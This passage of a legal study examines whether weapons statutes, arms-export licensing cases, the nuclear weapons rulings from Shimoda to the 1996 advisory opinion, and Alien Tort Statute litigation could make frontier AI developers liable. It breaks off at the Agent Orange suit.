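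The main offence is in section 175 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. It applies to anyone who knowingly "develops, produces, stockpiles, transfers, acquires, retains, or possesses" a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon. It also applies to anyone who "knowingly assists a foreign state or any organization to do so". The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. No attack needs to take place, because "for use as a weapon" includes developing or possessing an agent for anything other than a peaceful purpose. American courts can try an offence committed abroad if the offender or victim is American.

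The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is more explicit about private parties. Article VII requires each state to prohibit "natural and legal persons", meaning people and companies, from doing anything the convention forbids states to do, and to back the ban with criminal penalties. Chemical manufacturers must also report on certain substances and admit international inspectors, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate.

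Congress implemented the chemical treaty in 1998. Section 229 of title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime knowingly to develop, produce, acquire, transfer, possess or use a chemical weapon, or "to assist or induce, in any way, any person" to do so. This ban on assistance is wider than the one in the biological statute, which mentions only assistance to states and organisations.

In 2004 UN Security Council resolution 1540 extended the basic duty to states outside these treaties. It requires every government to ban private groups and individuals from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to ban others from assisting them.

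The main test of the chemical weapons statute arose from a family quarrel in Pennsylvania. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, learned that her husband had gotten her closest friend pregnant. She took one toxic chemical from her employer and bought another online, then spread them on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob over several months. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

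The statute, read literally, covered her. The U.S. Code's definition of a chemical weapon includes any toxic chemical, unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The U.S. Department of Justice argued in its brief to the Supreme Court that the plain text settled the case because hurting a love rival is not a peaceful purpose.

All nine justices rejected the conviction in *Bond v. United States* (2014), though for different reasons. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six, objected that the government's reading would create a "massive federal anti-poisoning regime". Ordinary assaults are a matter for the states, and he would not assume Congress meant to take them over unless it said so clearly. He therefore read "chemical weapon" in something like its everyday sense, which does not include what Bond did. Justice Scalia thought the statute plainly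 covered her and that Congress had no power to pass it in that form. Roberts avoided deciding how far Congress may use a treaty to legislate on matters the Constitution otherwise leaves to the states.

The ruling gives a frontier developer only modest help. Roberts left the statute in place for terrorism and mass poisoning, and a case about a model that helped with either would not be a local dispute like Bond's. The developer could still use his reasoning to argue that Congress would have used clearer words if it had meant "assist or induce, in any way" to cover companies that sell general-purpose software. That argument is weaker than Bond's because few people would regard frontier AI as a local matter for one state's police.

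### Whether a developer "knowingly assists"

Suppose a model gives a user real help towards a biological weapon. The developer holds no pathogen, and a general-purpose model is not a delivery system, so the only plausible charge against the developer would be assisting the user.

A prosecutor could point out that section 175 applies in peacetime and does not require the help to be physical or substantial, so advice might be enough. "Knowingly" is also easier to prove than the purpose required by the International Criminal Court's statute, because a developer that wants only the subscription fee can still act knowingly. American judges treat wilful blindness as knowledge if the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. This rule could cover a developer that had strong signs of a particular weapons project and shut down its monitoring to avoid learning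 more.

The assistance offence in section 175 covers helping an organisation, which federal criminal law defines as a person other than an individual. Helping a terrorist group may therefore fall under section 175, but the offence does not cover helping a lone student, one of the users people fear most. To prosecute someone for helping the student, prosecutors would have to use the general federal rule on accomplices, which requires an intent to facilitate the crime. The Supreme Court has accepted that a person who actively takes part with advance knowledge of the whole crime has that intent.

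Proving knowledge is a bigger problem, because section 175, read naturally, requires a developer to know that it is helping an organisation to make or obtain a weapon. As in a war crimes case, test results showing that the model could give such help would not prove that the developer knew it was doing so.

American law generally attributes to a company what its employees know. If the model answers a user and no employee sees the exchange, the company would generally not know about it. A prosecutor might argue that the model was acting as the company's agent, but the model is not a legal person, and a court would have to stretch existing law to treat its processing of the request as the company's knowledge.

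Congress addressed dangerous instructions in a separate 1999 law, which makes it a crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction only if the teacher intends the lesson to serve a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient means to use it for one. A note to the Act that created section 175, reproduced in the U.S. Code, states that the Act is not intended to restrict peaceful research.

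The defence therefore has the better argument when the developer makes an ordinary commercial release, but the prosecution does when staff knowingly continue to serve a weapons group. A case where an automated monitor flags the group's account and nobody reads the alert falls between the two. A jury might convict if managers had arranged for alerts to go unread, but simple understaffing looks more like negligence.

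Both weapons statutes also allow the US government to seek an injunction against the forbidden conduct or preparation for it, so it does not have to wait for an attack. The government would still have to connect the developer to the forbidden conduct, and evidence that a model is generally dangerous would not be enough. Neither statute gives private citizens this power, so they need another legal basis for relying on the statute, as has been attempted in a California lawsuit. A treaty could require governments to make releasing an unsafe model a crime, but the current treaty talks on autonomous weapons have a different subject.

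### Export licences for F-35 parts

Governments can also control a company by requiring it to ask permission. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 requires its members to refuse certain exports of conventional arms and their parts. Article 6 forbids an export if the state has "knowledge at the time of authorization" that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. If Article 6 does not apply, Article 7 requires the state to assess whether the arms could be used for serious violations of humanitarian law, consider ways to reduce the danger, and refuse the export if an "overriding risk" remains. The treaty affects the manufacturer only through its government's decision to grant or refuse a licence.

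The war in Gaza produced two challenges to such licences, both over the F-35 fighter. A group of countries builds the aircraft and keeps a shared pool of spare parts, from which Israel can draw. In September 2024 the British government concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with humanitarian law in Gaza, and suspended export licences for equipment that Israel might use there. It exempted F-35 parts unless they were identifiably going to Israel. Ministers said they could not cut Israel off from the pool without disrupting the whole programme, which they considered vital to NATO.

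Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, asked the High Court in London to declare the exception unlawful. The judges refused permission for the claim on 30 June 2025 in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (Males and Steyn, 2025).

Parliament has never made the Arms Trade Treaty part of British law, and an English court will normally interpret such a treaty only if it must do so to decide a question of domestic law. Lawyers call this a "domestic foothold". Al-Haq thought it had found one in the government's published licensing criteria, which rule out exports inconsistent with the treaty. The judges gave three reasons for disagreeing:

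1. The decision concerned national defence and foreign relations, which the constitution leaves to ministers.
2. The minister had not applied the criteria. He had made an exception to them, which the criteria themselves allowed.
3. Even if the court could look at the treaty, it should ask only whether the government's reading was "tenable", meaning reasonably arguable, and it was.

Al-Haq's argument from customary international law also failed. Males and Steyn noted that custom does not automatically become part of English law, though judges may draw on it.

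The court reviewed whether the minister had reasoned rationally and had a good reason to depart from his own policy. It gave him great latitude on both questions and found for him. The case ended in November 2025, when the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade*, largely because the minister had not purported to apply the criteria.

The court did not have to settle what the treaty means, but the arguments over it matter for AI. Al-Haq said that "knowledge" in Article 6 includes what a state ought to have known about a risk, while the government said it means actual knowledge that the arms would be used for the crimes. This disagreement is close to the dispute over suppliers' complicity, and the ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about it.

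Al-Haq also relied on the duty to prevent genocide. In Bosnia's case against Serbia, the World Court held in 2007 that this duty begins when a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk. Applying a general rule about duties to prevent an event, it also held that a state breaches the duty only if genocide then takes place. Under that rule, a government may be obliged to act before a disaster, but a claimant cannot establish a breach until the disaster happens.

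The Dutch case involved similar facts but different national law. In 2016 a Dutch minister issued a permanent licence that allowed companies to send F-35 parts to several countries, including Israel. After the war began, the minister reviewed the licence and left it unchanged. Three campaigning organisations, Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum, sued the state. They lost at first, but on 12 February 2024 an appeal court in The Hague found a clear risk that Israel would use the parts in serious violations of humanitarian law, and ordered the exports to stop.

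On 3 October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court (2025) overturned that judgment in part. It held that the Arms Trade Treaty and a similar set of EU rules do have effect in Dutch law, because the Dutch decree on military exports forbids licences that would conflict with international obligations. It also held that these rules exist partly to protect individual civilians. The minister therefore had to refuse the exports if there was a clear risk of serious violations. But the Supreme Court found that the appeal court should not have assessed the risk itself. Judges could decide which test the minister had to apply and whether the minister had applied it, and then order a new decision. The Supreme Court gave the minister six weeks to make one.

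In *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025), a letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced that Israel would remain excluded from the licence because a ceasefire then one month old was too recent to judge. A second review in May 2026 had the same result, according to the Dutch government's *Verslag Raad Buitenlandse Zaken Handel van 22 mei 2026* (2026), and another was due within six months. The campaigners thus lost the argument over who assesses the risk but kept the exclusion they had sued for. PAX's *Crucial victory* reports that no Dutch F-35 parts had gone directly to Israel since February 2024. Dutch parts can still go to other countries in the programme because the court's order did not cover those exports.

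The Dutch government had to reconsider because its decree tied every licence to the treaty, while the British criteria left room for exceptions. However, Verfassungsblog (2025) explains that the minister had to apply the treaty's test only because he had chosen to reopen the licence. The Dutch Supreme Court found no duty to reopen a licence when circumstances change. An AI licensing law without this duty would work badly, since users often discover what a model can do only after its release.

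A challenge of this kind is also possible only if the export requires a licence. The Arms Trade Treaty covers listed types of conventional weapons and their parts, and general-purpose AI models are not among them. A government can still require export licences for models under its own law. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced unpublished models, but in May it announced that it would withdraw the rule.

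### Nicaragua's case against Germany

States can take disputes over arms exports to the International Court of Justice, where national rules about treaties do not block a case. Nicaragua sued Germany there on 1 March 2024, arguing that Germany had broken the Genocide Convention and humanitarian law by supplying Israel with weapons and other support. According to *Nicaragua v. Germany before the ICJ* (2026), a briefing by the advocacy group Law for Palestine, the complaint also concerns Germany's obligations regarding companies under its jurisdiction.

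In April 2024 the judges refused Nicaragua's request for an emergency order by fifteen votes to one. They relied on Germany's account of its licensing system and on a sharp fall since November 2023 in the value of the licences it granted. But they reminded all states of their international obligations when transferring arms to parties to a conflict, and declined Germany's request to dismiss the case at that stage.

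Germany then challenged the court's power to hear the case, and both sides argued the point in The Hague in September 2026. *Germany asks UN top court to throw out Israel arms export case* (Van den Berg, 2026) reported the opening of the hearings. Germany says that no real dispute existed when Nicaragua sued. Ynet reported that Germany's lead lawyer accused Nicaragua of having no interest in the German view of the allegations, while Nicaragua pointed to its earlier messages to the German foreign ministry. Germany also relies on a rule from *Monetary Gold*, a 1954 case about gold looted from Rome. Under that rule, the court will not decide a claim if it would first have to judge the conduct of a state that is not a party. Israel is not a party to this case, but Nicaragua replies that it is complaining only about what Germany did.

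The judges have not yet ruled on these objections. Ynet expected a decision before the end of 2026, while GPIL's *Nicaragua v. Germany*, a University of Bonn commentary, expected one in the first half of 2027. If Germany's argument from *Monetary Gold* succeeds, it will also protect the governments of countries where frontier developers are based. A state that sued such a government for letting a developer supply a foreign army would first have to prove that the army had broken the law, and the army's own government would probably not be a party to the case.

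## Nuclear weapons before judges, 1963 to 2017

Treaties ban biological and chemical weapons by name, but until 2017 no general treaty did the same for nuclear weapons. People who wanted a court to condemn nuclear weapons had to argue from broader rules, many of them older than the bomb. Anyone who challenged a dangerous AI model in court today would be in a similar position, since no treaty bans such models by name.

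### Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki

Ryuichi Shimoda ran a small factory in Hiroshima. The atomic bomb of 6 August 1945 killed four of his daughters and one of his sons, and his own injuries left him unable to find work. In 1955 he and four others who had lost relatives or their health in the two bombings sued the Japanese government. Shimoda asked for 300,000 yen and the others for 200,000 each.

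The plaintiffs sued Japan because in the 1951 peace treaty it had waived all claims "of Japan and its nationals" arising from the war. They argued that the bombings were unlawful, that they could therefore have claimed damages from the United States and President Truman, and that Japan owed them compensation for giving up those claims.

On 10 August 1945, the government had protested through Switzerland that the new bomb violated the laws of war. In court, its lawyers dismissed that protest as the assertion of a country at war. They said no rule about atomic weapons had existed in 1945, and that the bombs had saved lives on both sides by hastening Japan's surrender.

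In their judgment of 7 December, the three judges of the Tokyo District Court (1963) agreed that a new weapon is lawful unless international law prohibits it, but they did not require the prohibition to mention the weapon. They said a court could also find a prohibition by interpreting existing rules, by drawing analogies from them, or by applying the principles behind them.

The judges found two violations, one of which was indiscriminate bombing. Under the customary law of the time, an attacker could bombard a whole city only if it was "defended", meaning that it was resisting ground troops trying to occupy it. In any other city, an attacker could bomb only military targets. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had soldiers and munitions factories, but no enemy army was nearby, and hundreds of thousands of civilians lived there. An atomic bomb aimed at a barracks would still destroy the city around it,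 so the judges treated the attacks as equivalent to blind bombing. They drew partly on draft rules of air warfare from 1923, which states had never adopted as a treaty, because they thought the main principles had become customary law.

The court was more guarded about the other violation, unnecessary suffering. The judges wrote that cruelty alone doesn't make a weapon unlawful, because the laws of war weigh suffering against military usefulness. But they doubted that the bombings had been necessary and considered the pain worse than that caused by poison gas, which was already illegal. They limited the ruling to the two attacks of 1945 and did not decide whether nuclear weapons are lawful in general.

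The court then dismissed the case. Japan had a right to compensation from the United States, but that right belonged to the state. Individuals had such a right only if a treaty granted it and gave them a way to enforce it, as the Versailles Treaty had for some claims against Germany after the First World War. Japanese courts could not hear a suit against the United States, because states are immune from one another's civil courts. American law also shielded the US government and the president from such suits. The plaintiffs therefore never had an enforceable claim, and Japan had taken nothing from them by waiving it.

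The judges thought Japan, by then prosperous, should do more for the survivors, but said this was a task for parliament and the cabinet. They closed by regretting the "political poverty" of the situation. One of them, Akira Takakuwa, recalled decades later that the ruling "took a lot of nerve", according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Striving to fill voids in Hiroshima, unfinished judgment, Part 12*. The ruling was the first to find the bombings illegal, and Morita (2023), in *Illegality of nuclear weapons continues to be questioned*, suggests that it laid the foundation for the later treaty banning nuclear weapons. Its value as a precedent rests only on its reasoning, because it came from a district court judging the conduct of a government that was not a party to the case.

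### French tests in the Pacific

A government can bring a claim that individuals cannot. In the early 1970s France was testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over French Polynesia. Australia complained that fallout was landing on its territory, and France replied that the amounts were negligible. Australia sued at the World Court on 9 May 1973, and New Zealand brought a parallel case. France denied that the court had jurisdiction and refused to appear.

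On 22 June 1973 the judges made an interim order to protect the parties' rights until the final judgment. They said, by eight votes to six, that France should avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory. France went on testing that summer and again in 1974.

In 1974, the French president and his ministers announced that France would move its nuclear tests underground after that year's series. In the *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974), the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to six that these statements had ended the dispute. A state can bind itself by a promise if it makes the promise publicly and intends to be bound, even if no other state accepts it or offers anything in return. Australia had wanted the atmospheric tests to stop, and France was now legally obliged to stop them, so the court had nothing left to decide.

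The court therefore never ruled on whether atmospheric testing was illegal. When France prepared to resume underground tests in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen its case. The judges refused because the 1974 judgment had dealt only with atmospheric tests.

The rule about promises applies to states, so a frontier developer's public promise to test its models before release is not binding under international law. The developer's home government could bind itself, though, by publicly promising other countries that it would require the tests.

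### The request for an advisory opinion

Both of these cases concerned particular explosions. In the early 1990s, lawyers', doctors' and peace organisations began campaigning for a ruling on nuclear weapons themselves. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026) credits this campaign, the World Court Project, with bringing about the court's 1996 opinion. The organisations could not put a question to the court themselves, so they needed governments to do it through the UN.

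The World Health Organization was the first to ask the International Court of Justice, in 1993, whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would be breaking its legal obligations, given the effects on health and the environment. The judges voted eleven to three not to answer. A specialised UN agency can ask only about matters within its own field, and the health effects of a nuclear explosion are the same whether or not the explosion was lawful. The court's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* adds that an agency responsible for public health cannot encroach on the work of other UN bodies. The court might refuse to answer a question about dangerous AI from the UN's telecommunications agency for the same reason.

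The General Assembly, in which every UN member has a vote, may ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion on any legal question. In December 1994 it asked the Court whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance".

Several governments, including the United States, Britain and France, urged the International Court of Justice not to answer the question. The Americans argued that it was vague and abstract, and that an opinion could undermine disarmament talks. In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the judges replied that they could answer abstract questions and that the political motives behind a request were irrelevant. They also denied that answering would mean making new law. An advisory opinion is legal advice to the body that requested it and does not bind states as a judgment does.

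### Human rights, the environment and the search for a ban

Opponents of nuclear weapons relied first on the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that forbids states to take life arbitrarily. The judges agreed that this right continues in wartime, but held that the laws of war then determine which killings are arbitrary, so the covenant added no separate test for a nuclear attack. They also declined to treat every nuclear attack as genocide, because a court could find genocidal intent only from the facts of a particular case.

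The argument from environmental law had more success. The judges stated that states now have a general obligation under international law to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states. But they did not believe that states had meant their environmental treaties to take away the right of self-defence. A military commander must weigh environmental damage when judging whether an attack is necessary and proportionate, but such damage does not automatically make the attack unlawful.

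These holdings matter for AI because most deployments happen in peacetime. The laws of war displaced the ordinary test for the right to life only because the question was about war, so they would not displace it for a commercial release. The environmental obligation is a version of the duty of prevention, which the World Court returned to in its climate opinion.

The judges then looked for a specific ban on nuclear weapons. Treaties already prohibited poison and poisonous gases, and some states argued that radiation counts as poison. The court disagreed, because governments had always understood those treaties to cover weapons whose main effect is to poison or asphyxiate. Other treaties restricted the testing, possession or location of nuclear weapons, and some kept them out of whole regions such as Latin America. The judges thought these treaties might foreshadow a general ban but did not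 amount to one. Several nuclear powers had joined the protocol to the Latin American treaty while reserving a right to reconsider their promise not to use the weapons, and no party had objected.

The judges also found no ban in customary law. No country had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and opponents took this as proof that states felt legally bound not to. The nuclear powers answered that the circumstances that might justify using one had fortunately not arisen. The judges found countries deeply divided over whether this restraint reflected a legal obligation, so they did not accept it as proof of a customary ban.

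Since 1961 the General Assembly had repeatedly declared the use of nuclear weapons illegal, but many states had voted against those resolutions or abstained. The 1961 resolution had also based its conclusion about nuclear weapons on general rules of war. The judges inferred from this that no specific rule had existed, because the Assembly could otherwise have cited it.

### What humanitarian law required

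That left the general principles of humanitarian law. The judges called two of them, distinction and the ban on unnecessary suffering, "cardinal". Most of this law was older than nuclear weapons, and the treaty conferences of 1949 and the 1970s had not dealt with those weapons. The judges held that the law applied to them anyway, because its humanitarian purpose covers all weapons, including "those of the future". Britain, Russia and the United States had all accepted at the hearings that it applied.

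The judges called the Martens clause an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology, but used it only to confirm that humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons. They did not ask whether these weapons violated "the dictates of public conscience", though the widest reading of the clause would have allowed them to.

The states disagreed about what these principles implied. Britain argued that a small nuclear weapon used against warships on the high seas, or troops in a thinly populated area, might kill few civilians. Its opponents said nobody could confine the blast and radiation to a military target. The judges accepted neither position. They noted that no government had specified when a limited nuclear strike would be justified, or shown that it would not escalate into all-out nuclear war. The use of nuclear weapons seemed "scarcely reconcilable" with humanitarian law,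 but the judges were not certain that every use would violate it.

They set out their conclusions in one procedural decision and six lettered paragraphs.

| Paragraph | What the judges decided | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural decision | The court will answer the General Assembly's question. | 13 to 1 |
| A | Neither custom nor treaty law specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons. | Unanimous |
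| B | Neither contains a comprehensive and universal ban on them as such. | 11 to 3 |
| C | A nuclear threat or attack that violates the UN Charter's ban on force and fails its requirements for self-defence is unlawful. | Unanimous |
| D | Any threat or use must also comply with humanitarian law and with treaties that deal expressly with nuclear weapons. | Unanimous |
| E | The threat or use would generally violate the laws of war, but the court cannot say whether it would be lawful in extreme self-defence. | 7 to 7, with the President's casting vote |
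| F | States must negotiate in good faith, and conclude, nuclear disarmament under strict international control. | Unanimous |

### The seven-to-seven vote

The court came closest to answering the question in paragraph E. The uncertainty in the paragraph's second half applies only to an "extreme circumstance of self-defence", in which a state's survival is at stake. The judges left that case open mainly because every state has a right to survive and because a considerable number of states had relied for years on nuclear deterrence, the policy of discouraging an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation.

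The fourteen judges split evenly, so President Mohammed Bedjaoui's casting vote decided the matter. The seven who voted against had different reasons. As *Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World Court* points out, three of them objected because the court had not found a complete ban. More judges than the vote suggests therefore thought a nuclear attack would at least usually be illegal. Protesters on trial for actions against nuclear bases later relied on that part of the opinion.

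Vice-President Stephen Schwebel, an American, made the best case for the nuclear powers. *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Schwebel* describes a "titanic tension between State practice and legal principle". He argued that nuclear states had deployed these weapons for fifty years, which implied a readiness to use them, and that much of the world had accepted this or relied on it for protection. He did not see how a customary ban could form against the practice of all five permanent members of the Security Council and their many allies.

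Schwebel's main example was the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq understood an American warning as a nuclear threat, and this may have deterred it from using chemical and biological weapons. Schwebel considered such a threat lawful and "intensely desirable". He accepted that an attack killing many millions of people indiscriminately could not be lawful. He also thought the court should have given no opinion if it had nothing to say about extreme self-defence.

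The French judge, Gilbert Guillaume, went further and concluded that the court had implicitly accepted deterrence, according to the United Nations' summary of the judges' views, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*. He reasoned that if the law has no rule for a state fighting for its survival, that state may do as it thinks fit. Bedjaoui rejected this reading, saying that the court had recorded an uncertainty in the law and that nobody should take this as permission.

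Guillaume has the stronger argument if states may do whatever no rule forbids, as the World Court's predecessor suggested in the *Lotus* case of 1927. The 1996 judges neither endorsed nor rejected that principle, saying it made no difference because the nuclear powers had already accepted that humanitarian law limited them.

Christopher Weeramantry of Sri Lanka wrote the fullest argument for a total ban. He thought radiation was plainly a poison and that any use of nuclear weapons would break the rules on distinction, proportionality and unnecessary suffering. He also argued that no credible legal system could contain a rule permitting an act that might destroy the civilisation the system belonged to.

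Abdul Koroma of Sierra Leone objected that the court had addressed the survival of states when the General Assembly had asked about a weapon. A government that wanted to use the weapon would now decide for itself whether its survival was at stake. The *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma* maintained that the existing law was clear enough for a definite finding.

Rosalyn Higgins, the British judge, objected that the majority had never applied the rules of humanitarian law step by step to show why nuclear weapons would "generally" break them, and that they were wrong to declare the remaining question unanswerable. Her criticism is fair, since a government reading paragraph E cannot tell which uses "generally" covers.

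Judges on the majority side were also uneasy. Shi Jiuyong of China voted for paragraph E but called deterrence a policy with no legal value in forming customary law. He noted that the states practising it were powerful but made up a small fraction of the world's countries, and that international law treats all states as equals.

### The duty to negotiate disarmament

In paragraph F, the judges unanimously addressed a question the General Assembly had not asked. In Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, each member "undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. The judges held that states must not only negotiate but also achieve a precise result, nuclear disarmament in all its aspects. Bedjaoui went further in his separate declaration and said that the duty had become customary law, which would make it binding on nuclear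 states outside the treaty.

The Marshall Islands tried to enforce this duty. The United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons there between 1946 and 1958, and some islanders had never been able to return home. On 24 April 2014 the country filed cases at the World Court against all nine nuclear-armed states, accusing them of failing to negotiate. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance. The other six did not consent, so the cases against them went no further. India and Pakistan had never joined the treaty, so the claims against them depended on the argument that the duty was also part of customary law.

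The World Court dismissed all three remaining cases on 5 October 2016 without deciding whether anyone had broken the duty. Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases* reports that the votes were nine to seven in the cases against India and Pakistan and eight to eight in the case against Britain, where the President's casting vote again broke the tie. The court can decide only a dispute that already exists when the case begins, and the majority required evidence that each government had known, or must have known, that the Marshall Islands opposed its position.

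The Marshall Islands relied partly on a speech its delegation had given at a conference in Mexico two months before suing. In it, the delegation accused nuclear-armed states as a group of failing in their legal obligations. The majority found the speech too general to create a dispute with any one state, and held that filing the lawsuit could not create one either.

The *Dissenting opinion of Vice-President Yusuf* argues that the British case was different, because the evidence showed a dispute taking shape before the Marshall Islands sued. The majority's requirement looks easy to meet by sending a specific complaint and waiting for an answer, but a second attempt may come too late. In February 2017 Britain changed the terms on which it accepts the court's jurisdiction. It now excludes disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear powers recognised by the treaty also consent.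 Germany has since raised the same objection, that no dispute existed, in Nicaragua's case over arms exports. A country planning to sue over a foreign AI model should therefore begin with a diplomatic note that names the model and the duty it thinks the other government is breaking.

The Marshall Islands had also sued the United States in a federal court in California, seeking a declaration that the United States had broken Article VI and an order to negotiate in good faith. A district judge dismissed the case in 2015, Courthouse News reported, finding that the Marshall Islands lacked standing and that an order to negotiate would intrude on the executive's powers.

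On 31 July 2017 three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, unanimously upheld the dismissal. McKeown (2017), in *Republic of the Marshall Islands v. United States*, wrote that Article VI is not self-executing, so American courts cannot enforce it. Article VI uses the word "undertakes", which Chief Justice Roberts had relied on in *Medellín*. McKeown also held that a court order could not remedy the harm the Marshall Islands alleged, and that the case raised a political question because the Constitution leaves diplomacy to the executive.

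American courts would probably also decline to enforce an AI treaty in which governments "undertake" to negotiate limits or to regulate developers, unless Congress passed an implementing law. AI also currently has no counterpart to Article VI. The duty in paragraph F came from a treaty that nearly every country had joined, and the judges did not suggest that a technology's dangers alone oblige states to negotiate about it.

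### From applicable principles to a ban

In July 2017, the same month as the Ninth Circuit's ruling, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 2021. Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and the Compact* (2018) explains that the treaty comprehensively bans activities related to nuclear weapons and provides for helping victims and cleaning up contaminated land. Members must also use their own laws to stop people on their territory from doing what the treaty prohibits, so it can apply to companies that make parts for the weapons. But the nuclear-armed states did not take part in the negotiations, and most of these companies are based in those states or their allies.

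The earlier cases show why opponents of nuclear weapons needed a new treaty. The judges in Tokyo and The Hague rejected the argument that new weapons are exempt from existing law, and a government that used AI in war could not rely on that argument either. But accepting that general principles apply changed very little for the nuclear powers, which told the World Court that humanitarian law governed their weapons and still kept them.

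To turn an applicable principle into a ban on a technology, a claimant has to show that every use would violate it. The World Court did not find this even for a bomb designed to destroy cities, because it could not rule out a lawful use in some extreme case. A frontier AI developer could point to its customers' everyday work instead of an extreme case. A claim against a particular use, such as the one in Tokyo, is easier to win on the law than a claim against the technology itself, but it usually comes after the harm has happened.

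The 1996 reasoning does favour a claimant in one respect. The judges stopped short of finding every use of nuclear weapons unlawful partly because a state has a right to survive, and a company has no such right to set against the danger it creates. The company's government might still argue that national security depends on having the most capable models. If that government and others kept allowing releases, Schwebel's argument from state practice would count against a customary ban, however many resolutions the General Assembly passed.

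People who fear that AI could destroy civilisation might prefer to rely on Weeramantry, who denied that any legal system could permit an act that would do so. But he wrote a minority opinion, and it dealt with a weapon whose effects were already known from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In a case about an AI model, the claimant would first have to prove that releasing it could cause a catastrophe.

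## Makers of weapons and surveillance tools sued in civil courts, 1980 to 2026

The survivors of Hiroshima and the Marshall Islands brought claims against governments, not against the firms that helped build the bombs. From the 1990s, foreigners also tried suing companies in the United States for helping governments break international law. They relied on the Alien Tort Statute, which Congress passed in 1789 with foreign diplomats in mind. On 23 June 2026 the Supreme Court ended nearly all such claims, in a case about surveillance technology built for China.

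### A law about ambassadors

The Alien Tort Statute gives federal courts the power to hear a foreigner's suit for a tort (a civil wrong, such as assault) committed "in violation of the law of nations or a treaty of the United States". In the 1780s, someone assaulted a French diplomat in Philadelphia, and a New York constable entered the Dutch ambassador's house to arrest a servant. The national government had no courts that could deal with either complaint. Congress passed the statute soon afterwards, but litigants hardly used it for almost two hundred years, according to the history in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026).

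That changed with *Filártiga v. Peña-Irala*. Joel Filártiga, a Paraguayan doctor, alleged that a police officer had kidnapped his son and tortured him to death in revenge for the father's politics. The officer later moved to New York, and the family sued him there. In 1980 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, let the case proceed. The judges held that torture by officials violated customary international law and that the statute let people sue in federal court when their rights under that law had been violated.

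Jurisdiction is different from a cause of action, which is a legal right to sue for a particular wrong. The judges in *Filártiga* did not identify a law that expressly gave the family that right. For the next 46 years, lawyers argued about whether plaintiffs needed such a law.

In 1995 the same court held, in a suit against the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, that private people can violate some international rules, including those against genocide and war crimes. Companies became obvious targets because they had money and often had offices in the United States, while the officials who had committed the abuses were usually out of reach. Plaintiffs sued oil companies, mining companies and banks, typically for aiding and abetting a foreign government. Few won a final judgment, but some companies paid millions of dollars to settle.

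Congress passed a narrower law, the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. It lets victims of torture, and the families of people killed unlawfully, claim damages from an individual who acted with a foreign government's authority. Unlike the Alien Tort Statute, American citizens can also use it. But the Supreme Court held in 2012 that "individual" means a human being, so nobody can use the Act to sue a company.

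The Supreme Court first interpreted the Alien Tort Statute in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004). American drug agents had arranged for Mexicans to abduct Humberto Alvarez-Machain, a Mexican doctor, and bring him to the United States for trial over the murder of a colleague. After his acquittal, he sued one of the abductors for arbitrary detention.

The justices held that the statute only gives courts jurisdiction and does not itself create a right to sue. They also thought that Congress in 1789 had expected judges to hear claims for a few wrongs already known to the common law. The English jurist William Blackstone had listed three: violating a safe conduct (a government's promise of safe passage), infringing the rights of ambassadors, and piracy. Modern judges could therefore recognise a few more claims, if they met two conditions:

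1. The international rule had to be as clearly defined and as widely accepted as Blackstone's three.
2. Allowing the claim had to be prudent, given its effects on foreign policy and the role of Congress.

Alvarez-Machain's claim failed the first condition because no settled rule of international law prohibited a detention of less than a day followed by a prompt transfer to lawful authorities.

### Agent Orange and the rules on poison

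The Agent Orange case tested whether a manufacturer could be liable for a product that a government had used in war. From 1962 to January 1971, the American military sprayed herbicides over South Vietnam to strip forest cover and destroy crops that fed enemy soldiers. Agent Orange was an equal mixture of two weedkillers, contaminated with highly toxic dioxin. JURIST's *France court rejects US Agent Orange case* reports nearly 20,000 missions and about 50 million litres sprayed, sometimes at up to 20 times the concentration the manufacturers recommended.

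In January 2004 Vietnamese victims and an association representing them sued Dow, Monsanto and other herbicide manufacturers in a New York court. They blamed the herbicides for miscarriages, birth defects and cancers, and said the companies had helped the United States commit war crimes. They asked for damages and an order to clean up the contaminated land.

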